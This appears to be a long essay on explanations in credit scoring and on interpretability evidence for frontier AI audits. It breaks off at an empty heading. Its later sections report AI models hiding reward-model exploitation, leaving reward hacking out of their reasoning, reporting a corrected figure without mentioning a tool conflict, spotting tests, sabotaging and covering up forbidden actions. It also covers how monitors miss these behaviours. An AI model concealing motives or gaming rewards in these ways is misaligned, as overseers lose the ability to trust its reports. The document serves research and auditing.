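The readable model matched XGBoost, and FICO gave the team its Recognition Award. Most of the improvement seems to have come from sorting the inputs into bands, as scorecard developers have always done. Banding raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.030, while the ten-group structure improved on a single large scorecard by only 0.001.

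An even simpler model from IBM won first place. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which presents IBM's explanation software, the model consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72 percent accurate, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind. The evaluators were data scientists who saw the explanations without the predictions. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm behind IBM's entry and found an AUC of only 0.621, probably because a short set of yes-or-no rules puts applicants into two groups and can't rank them within each group. A lender could use such a model to approve or refuse loans, but not to set interest rates by risk.

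The contest shows that readable models can be good enough for one modest dataset with carefully prepared inputs. It is much weaker evidence that they would be good enough for a lender with hundreds of raw inputs, where boosted trees have more interactions to find.

A readable model also doesn't remove the problem of choosing which reasons to give. To explain a prediction, Chen and colleagues select the two groups of factors that add most to the risk, then the two most important factors in each group. For one demonstration applicant, two of the four resulting reasons are "average months in file is 48 or less" and "average months in file is 69 or less", which is redundant because the first implies the second.

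### When the explainer has something to gain

An explanation can be true and still serve the person who gives it better than the person who receives it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial situations. Developers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

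Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The explanation depends on the method used, its settings, the reference group and the exact model, and a lender can defend many combinations of these. On a public dataset of German borrowers, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A developer might find all of them useful, but a bank might tell an applicant only that a higher income would have got her the loan, when a different postal code would have done so too.

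The bank in this example has told the truth, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that.

They advise an outside examiner to ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation is even consistent with the model, she must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. Once she can do that, she can test directly for whatever worries her, such as worse treatment of one group of applicants. They conclude that if the public is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the opaque model.

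This is good advice for an examiner, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who can't run the model and is legally entitled to reasons. Lending is also only partly adversarial, because a bank loses business when it refuses a good borrower over a mistake in her file, so it has some interest in helping her find the mistake.

A bank that fixes its method and reference group in advance can't pick a convenient explanation for each applicant, but it could still choose the method that is most convenient overall. It is therefore better for someone outside the lending business to make the choice.

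A simpler model would reduce this freedom to choose between explanations, but not eliminate it. Even a traditional scorecard can produce two different lists of reasons that both comply with American rules. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to abuse, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### What attributions cannot tell a user

An accurate explanation can still mislead someone who uses it to answer the wrong question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the full difference from the reference group's average, as described earlier for SHAP. It is linear if, in a model with no interactions, each input gets the contribution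 it would get on its own.

Two invented models, each with card utilization as its only input, illustrate the problem. The reference applicant uses 20 percent of her credit limit, and the refused applicant uses 80 percent.

| Utilization | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 80% (refused applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

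Utilization contributes 0.30 in both models because it has to account for the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.40. But if the applicant reduces her utilization to 70 percent, her risk falls in model A and rises in model B, and she can't tell from the contribution which model applies to her.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalized this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in an input. If the type of model is flexible enough, there are models that respond in each way and produce the same attribution. Any test that tries to tell the two responses apart from the attribution alone must then satisfy, in the worst case:

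> sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the response in question that the test detects, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly rules out. For a coin flip, the two add up to 1, so a test with that total is no better than guessing.

The theorem requires the reference data to include values outside the small range the user is asking about, which is nearly always the case. It also requires a type of model that can take the shapes in question near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and attributions describe linear models correctly. Boosted trees don't strictly meet the second requirement because their output changes in steps, but stepped versions of models A and B would cause the same confusion.

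Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that real models behave this badly. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including a small one on credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data.

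This result can be reconciled with the FinRegLab and Stanford study, in which SHAP clearly beat LIME on complex credit models. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about changes near the applicant's current values, which LIME is designed to describe, while the FinRegLab and Stanford tests changed several factors at once or compared different applicants. SHAP can therefore support the statement that certain factors set an applicant apart from approved borrowers, but it can't support advice that a small improvement in one of them would help her.

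Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In one example, they asked whether a 5 percent change in ten features would move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of the models that were this sensitive, with no false alarms, provided the output couldn't change too abruptly. Perturbation tests and checked counterfactuals follow the same principle.

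Grouping the inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, but proves a positive result for attributions to groups. That result supports calculating contributions for groups of related variables, although it doesn't show which variables to group.

### How much accuracy is at stake

Lenders who defend opaque models reply that better predictions also help borrowers, since someone who would repay a loan would rather get it than a perfect explanation of why she was refused. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of American adults have little or no traditional credit history, and that machine learning shows particular promise for assessing them.

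The usual evidence that complex models are more accurate is a 2015 comparison of 41 methods. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that in this comparison, ensembles, which combine many models as boosting does, consistently improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. That gain is substantial, but the comparison may overstate the advantage of complex models, since banding the inputs alone improved logistic regression by 0.03 in the FICO data.

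More recently, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the boosting programs. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on large numbers of other tables, and it makes predictions by reading a lender's past loans alongside the new application. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank about 14 more correctly than CatBoost.

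The gap between simple and complex models also depends on the amount of data. With samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. A small lender that chose CatBoost's boosted trees over logistic regression would have gained only 0.004 in AUC, with a model that is harder to explain.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points, and CatBoost overestimated it by a mean of 1.27 points. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. Baesens and colleagues consider underestimation a minor problem for approving loans but a serious one in risk management models. Recalibration can often correct such errors, but lenders should do it before claiming the complex model is better.

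### Constrained and additive models

One option between a traditional scorecard and unrestricted trees is for lenders to keep the trees but impose monotonic constraints, which might require, for example, that predicted risk never fall as missed payments increase. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the resulting loss in performance on five public datasets with three boosting programs. On the two largest datasets, the constraints reduced AUC by about 0.2 percent or less. The largest loss was on a dataset of Polish companies with 64 inputs and about 7,000 training cases, where AUC fell by an average of 2.4 percent and the error in the predicted probabilities grew by 12.9 percent.

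Constraints in the wrong direction reduced performance much more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints in XGBoost, AUC fell by an average of 8.6 percent, and by 21.2 percent on one dataset. A lender should therefore leave an input unconstrained if its effect is uncertain or changes direction, as can happen with utilization.

A correct constraint solves part of the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. If risk can't fall as utilization rises, model B is impossible, and the applicant knows that reducing her utilization won't hurt her. But constrained trees are still opaque, because nobody can tell from reading them how much each input mattered.

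Additive models are easier to read. An explainable boosting machine cycles through the inputs, building small trees for one input at a time. The developer can add up the trees for each input and draw its effect as a single curve. Some versions add effects for pairs of inputs. The two-variable model used earlier to compare methods has this form, and a lender could show its interaction in a four-cell table.

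*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) calls additive models and their extensions ideal for regulated industries. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models lose accuracy when the result depends mostly on interactions among many inputs. A lender can't know in advance whether its data are like that, so it has to build an additive model to find out.

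Hybrid models keep a readable model and add a correction for what it misses. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* keeps the correction as a separate term and defines an interpretability ratio for each prediction. A lender could use such a ratio to identify refusals that depend heavily on the correction and send them to a loan officer.

A lender can also use a surrogate to make the decisions. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, 2018) describes how the Spanish bank BBVA trained interpretable copies of its opaque credit models and put them into production in place of the originals. Because the copy makes the decisions, the bank no longer has to worry about whether it is faithful to the original.

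The linear proxy in the two-variable example gave the wrong main reason for the refusal, but that reason would be correct if the lender used the proxy to make the decision. However, the estimated risk for people with a recent delinquency but low utilization would rise from 0.20 to 0.49. That is still just below the cutoff, so they would get their loans, but a lender that set interest rates by risk would overcharge them.

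### A rule for reviewers

Rudin suggested two rules for policymakers. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither tells a reviewer what to do when the opaque model really is better. Four questions, asked in this order, cover that case too:

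1. How badly could a wrong decision or a wrong reason hurt someone? If the answer is "not much", as with most marketing offers, the opaque model can stay, with ordinary checks. Otherwise, continue.
2. How much better is the opaque model than the best readable one? The lender should put real effort into an additive model with well-prepared inputs, and test both models on loans made after the training period. If the gain is within the margin of error or would improve very few decisions, require the simpler model.
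3. Do the explanations pass the tests for this particular use, including for small groups of applicants? If they don't, and the lender can't fix them, require the simpler model, however accurate the opaque one is.
4. Does the person who chose the explanation benefit from a convenient one? If so, accept the opaque model only if someone independent approved the method and settings in advance and can run the model directly. Otherwise, require the simpler model.

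Reviewers shouldn't weigh the third answer against the second when the explanation is for a refused applicant. American and European law require a true account of the decision, however well the model predicts. Supervisors can be more flexible about capital models, where safeguards such as output floors can make up for some missing explanation.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and approves 60,000. With its best additive model, 3.0 percent of approved borrowers would default, compared with 2.7 percent with boosted trees, so the trees would prevent 180 defaults a year. An independent validator chose the reference group and can run the model. The stated reasons pass the perturbation test for 99.5 percent of refused applicants overall, but for only 90 percent of those with less than a year of credit history.

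The lender fails the third question for applicants with short histories. It could use the additive model for them and keep the trees for everyone else, after checking that the split doesn't create new problems. But these applicants are among the people complex models are supposed to help most. The lender should measure how many of them the additive model would wrongly refuse, and keep working on the explanations if the number is large.

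## What interpretability evidence about frontier AI models consists of

A reviewer who doubts a bank's explanations can require a simpler model, but an auditor of a frontier AI model can't, because nobody has built a readable model with comparable abilities. The auditor has to rely on what researchers can learn about the opaque model from stand-ins they build for parts of it, translations of its internal state into words, and the reasoning it writes before it answers. All of these are surrogate explanations in the wide sense, and researchers have measured at least some of the error in each.

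### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, does further calculations on each list. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

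These lists of numbers are the model's activations. Anyone with full access to the model can record them exactly, but unlike a lender's inputs, they don't have names. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single artificial neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread each concept over many neurons.

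An explanation of a language model can fail by misidentifying what a pattern inside the model represents, a problem that credit explanations rarely have. SHAP might give credit utilization too much weight, but nobody disputes what utilization means. A researcher who reports that a model relied on a concept such as deception must first show that some pattern in the model's numbers represents deception.

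### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to supply the missing names. It is a network that converts an activation h into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few that remain. Training minimizes:

> |h − ĥ|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. λ scales the penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with as few features as possible. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, such as "chocolate in recipes".

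Even a small reconstruction error can matter a great deal, so a more revealing test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who reads the features can't see what the autoencoder lost, which may be relevant to safety.

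The labels add an error that the formula doesn't measure. Addition is one of the few tasks in which researchers can check a label against every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labeled addition features from sample passages alone. For example, they mistook a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect "dozens of gradations of refusal features" to be much harder to tell apart.

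Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word. An auditor who monitored only one feature labeled "deception" could likewise miss most of the model's deception.

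Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost much of its enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders in 2025. In March it reported that the autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

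The comparison with probes isn't entirely fair, because training a probe requires labeled examples of what researchers are looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal something they hadn't thought to look for. In a 2026 audit experiment that tested this advantage, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Some researchers are still trying to improve them. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* and presented a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

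The Jacobian lens is another tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers. It measures how small changes in those layers affect later results, and averages the measurements over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and built a version that mostly discards them. Their version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still uses a single linear map for each layer, so it could share the weakness of a lender's linear proxy.

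### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A list of features describes the model's state at one point but not how the model got there. To address this, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model, in which a more readable network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Each of its features takes its input from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

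The replacement model resembles a lender's global proxy, except that it has to imitate the original's intermediate results as well as its final output. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. That rate would be very poor for a proxy that only had to approve or refuse loans, but it is more respectable here because a model can choose from many thousands of tokens, and the test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. The average error in the rebuilt MLP outputs was higher for the more capable model, at about 21.7 percent for Haiku and 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model.

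To explain a single response, the researchers adjust the replacement model in two ways. They add back the difference between the real and rebuilt outputs at every layer and token as a fixed error term, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The adjusted model then produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

This perfect match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers added whatever was missing. Likewise, a correct total is not evidence that Shapley values are right.

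The adjustments make it possible to draw an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another and the output. In one example, the model completed the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter to a feature that promotes "DAG". The strength of a connection is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

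A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the weakest ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of the behavior by 20 percent. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. They chose not to measure how much of the behavior the diagram accounts for, because it often leaves out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. An auditor is therefore likely to see a simplified diagram of an already reduced graph, with error measured only for the earlier stages.

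The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace where their influence came from. For one representative prompt, features accounted for 61 percent of the influence on the output under a strict measure that rewards complete explanations. In another case, the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because auditors are especially interested in unusual prompts, and the transcoder is likely to be least accurate on them.

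Freezing the attention patterns also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. When asked in which year World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

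Researchers check a graph against the original model with perturbation tests much like those for credit explanations. They suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the actual effect of suppressing the first. They also made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects.

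The tests of individual graphs were more lenient. The researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and reported results from the layer with the largest effect. A lender that tried several donors for each refused applicant and kept the most favorable result would also make its explanations look better than they were.

Making a graph easier to read can make it less faithful to the original model. For a prompt about capital cities, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer and hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which may be how the original model works.

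In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so an auditor who receives a few impressive graphs needs to know how many prompts the developer tried.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents free software for drawing the graphs. Its developers tested the software on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but frontier models are probably much larger. Outsiders would also need access to a frontier model's internals to repeat its developer's work.

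### Tools that translate activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. The text is judged by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

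The verbalizer would produce nonsense if the researchers started with unmodified copies, so they first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets, each paired with the activations from the end of its snippet. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from those texts more accurately. The score is R-squared, as for a linear proxy, but it compares real activations with reconstructed ones. The natural language autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

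The score measures how useful a description is to the reconstructor, and a false description can be useful. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, showed this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It compared an autoencoder trained normally with one trained on summaries that Claude was asked to make false. The normal autoencoder scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68, although a Claude model judged 99.3 percent of the latter's claims implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, training for reconstruction reduced the share of plausible claims from 21 percent to 7.6 percent.

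One possible reason is that the descriptions usually end by quoting the last word or fragment of the text correctly, even when everything else is wrong. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each summary scored 0.67. The rest of the description, where an auditor would look for motives, may add very little to the score.

Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more truthful descriptions than this small one, but scored only 0.61. In the same outside test, its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims about people or other entities and 24 percent for claims about details. For instance, given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* argues that the descriptions are mostly invented unless the developer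 changes the reward.

These figures cover claims that anyone can check by reading the text. An auditor is more interested in claims about the model's internal state, which nobody can check as directly. Recurring claims were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur at several tokens. They also recommend confirming those themes with an independent method.

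The researchers' best example of independent confirmation began when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. The tool helped them decide where to look, but they confirmed the suspicion by searching the training data and finding such examples.

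The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behavior. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included an instruction showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the tool's description to read that even numbers were penalized, converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and applied it. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description changed the rhyme only about half the time.

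Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test without saying so in its output. This matters because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users.

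These percentages are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model treats something as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any of them showed a sign of this. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method detected fewer cases than the model's written output did, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage. Examining every token would take a lot of computation, since the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

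### Written reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this text without access to the activations, so it is the easiest evidence to obtain. It is also the model's own description of its work, and researchers have not fitted it to the model's internal calculations the way they fit a transcoder.

Written reasoning has one advantage over a post-hoc explanation. It can be part of the calculation, because the model reads its earlier text as it continues. If a problem has more steps than the model can complete internally, the model has to write some of them down. But it can leave out steps it can complete internally, as well as considerations that influenced its answer. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool and reported 491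 without mentioning the conflict.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

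Over the same run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while the characteristics of solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, a sample that began with 100 of them would have changed like this:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
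| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a 10 percent improvement, even though the problem had grown by a quarter.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the size of the effect could differ in a production model. Google could measure the omissions only because the shortcuts left traces in the model's solutions. An auditor has nothing to compare the reasoning with when a motive leaves no such trace.

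More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Blind tests with planted behavior

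As Alonso and Carbó did with SHAP, AI researchers can also test their tools against a known answer. They train a model to have a hidden motive and ask auditors who don't know the motive to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described such a test in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. They first gave it synthetic documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

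Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden motive, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and probing questions. Because these teams had the training data as well as the weights, their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

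Later work suggests that the training data mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which automated auditors succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data did not include the documents about the invented paper. The autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A developer's real training data might contain no such documents, or too few for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

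Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on generic text. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and use different combinations of tools. To win, it had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic reports these success rates for auditors without access to the training data:

| Auditor's tools | Found the hidden motive |
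|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |
| Questioning and other interpretability tools, but no natural language autoencoder | Less than 3% |

Activation-to-text tools therefore added something that questioning did not. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the results in any combination of tools. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive connecting those habits.

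However, the activation-to-text tool did not help the auditor find significantly more of the model's odd habits. It also gave no benefit when the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the synthetic documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only this part, because they assumed the cause lay in the later stages of training and looked there first.

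The result also depended on which layer the tool read. The successful tool read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature related to the motive. A version that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not the motive. An auditor of a real model would have no earlier research showing which layer to read.

The scoring may also have favored the tool slightly. The researchers thought the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. They adjusted the rubric until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports, then applied it to every run. This is a reasonable way to build a grader, but researchers with no stake in the tool should repeat the exercise.

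At a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, ten investigations would include at least one success between 72 and 80 percent of the time if the runs were independent. But the auditor would then have to recognize the right report among about nine wrong ones. The model in these runs also always had a hidden motive, so the results don't show how often the same auditor would report one in a model that had none.

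"Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes another planted-behavior test. Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly and tested whether its usual audit methods would catch them. The result is encouraging for detecting crude sabotage, but it is weak evidence about behavior that a model conceals.

### Developers' own assessments

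In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand how AI systems work internally before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. At the time, Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to explain fully how neural networks work.

By December 2026 the team had substantially changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier. The team also has more urgent work, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behavior, which the model's written reasoning may not show.

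Anthropic now runs production monitors based on activation-to-text tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This admission is more credible than a claim of success, because Anthropic developed the tools and has an interest in making them look good.

The two parts of the assessment are compatible because a monitor that misses many problems can still be useful for the ones it catches, and staff can investigate its alarms by other means. But if a developer cites the same tool as evidence that its model has no hidden motive, the tool must rarely miss one. In the 2026 blind test, the auditors that used it missed the motive at least 85 percent of the time.

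## Judging interpretability evidence in a frontier AI audit

In a frontier AI audit, outside auditors check a developer's safety claims, some of which now rest partly on interpretability tools. The White House, the European Union and California have encouraged outside scrutiny of frontier models, but none has explained how auditors should judge interpretability evidence. Banks and their supervisors have worked on a similar problem for years, and auditors can adapt much of what they learned.

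### Who wants these audits

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

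In December the companies agreed to deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could start a month before the companies must have standards to audit against, and nobody has set a date for them to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the auditor would "monitor model safety", which is vaguer than assessing controls and could be a broader job.

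Interpretability could come into the audits, although it appears in neither the four layers nor the December dates. For example, if Anthropic counts its activation-to-text monitors among its controls, an auditor assessing whether the controls work will have to find out how often the monitors miss something.

The European Union comes closest to asking for interpretability evidence in the safety and security chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators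 after reasonable efforts. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, written reasoning, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The access rule matters a great deal for interpretability because sparse autoencoders and activation-to-text tools can't work without activations.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also treats a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk. It lists techniques that increase transparency among the ways to show that a test is sound, and its example is reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". By that standard, an evaluator should have rejected the written reasoning from the Google training run described earlier, because the model increasingly left out its shortcuts. But the Code's example doesn't specify how a company would show that its traces are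 representative.

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), relies on disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, frontier developers must publish a report before deploying a model, with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any third-party evaluators. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A developer can cite interpretability research in its report, but the law doesn't require anyone to check it.

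### What auditors would need to see

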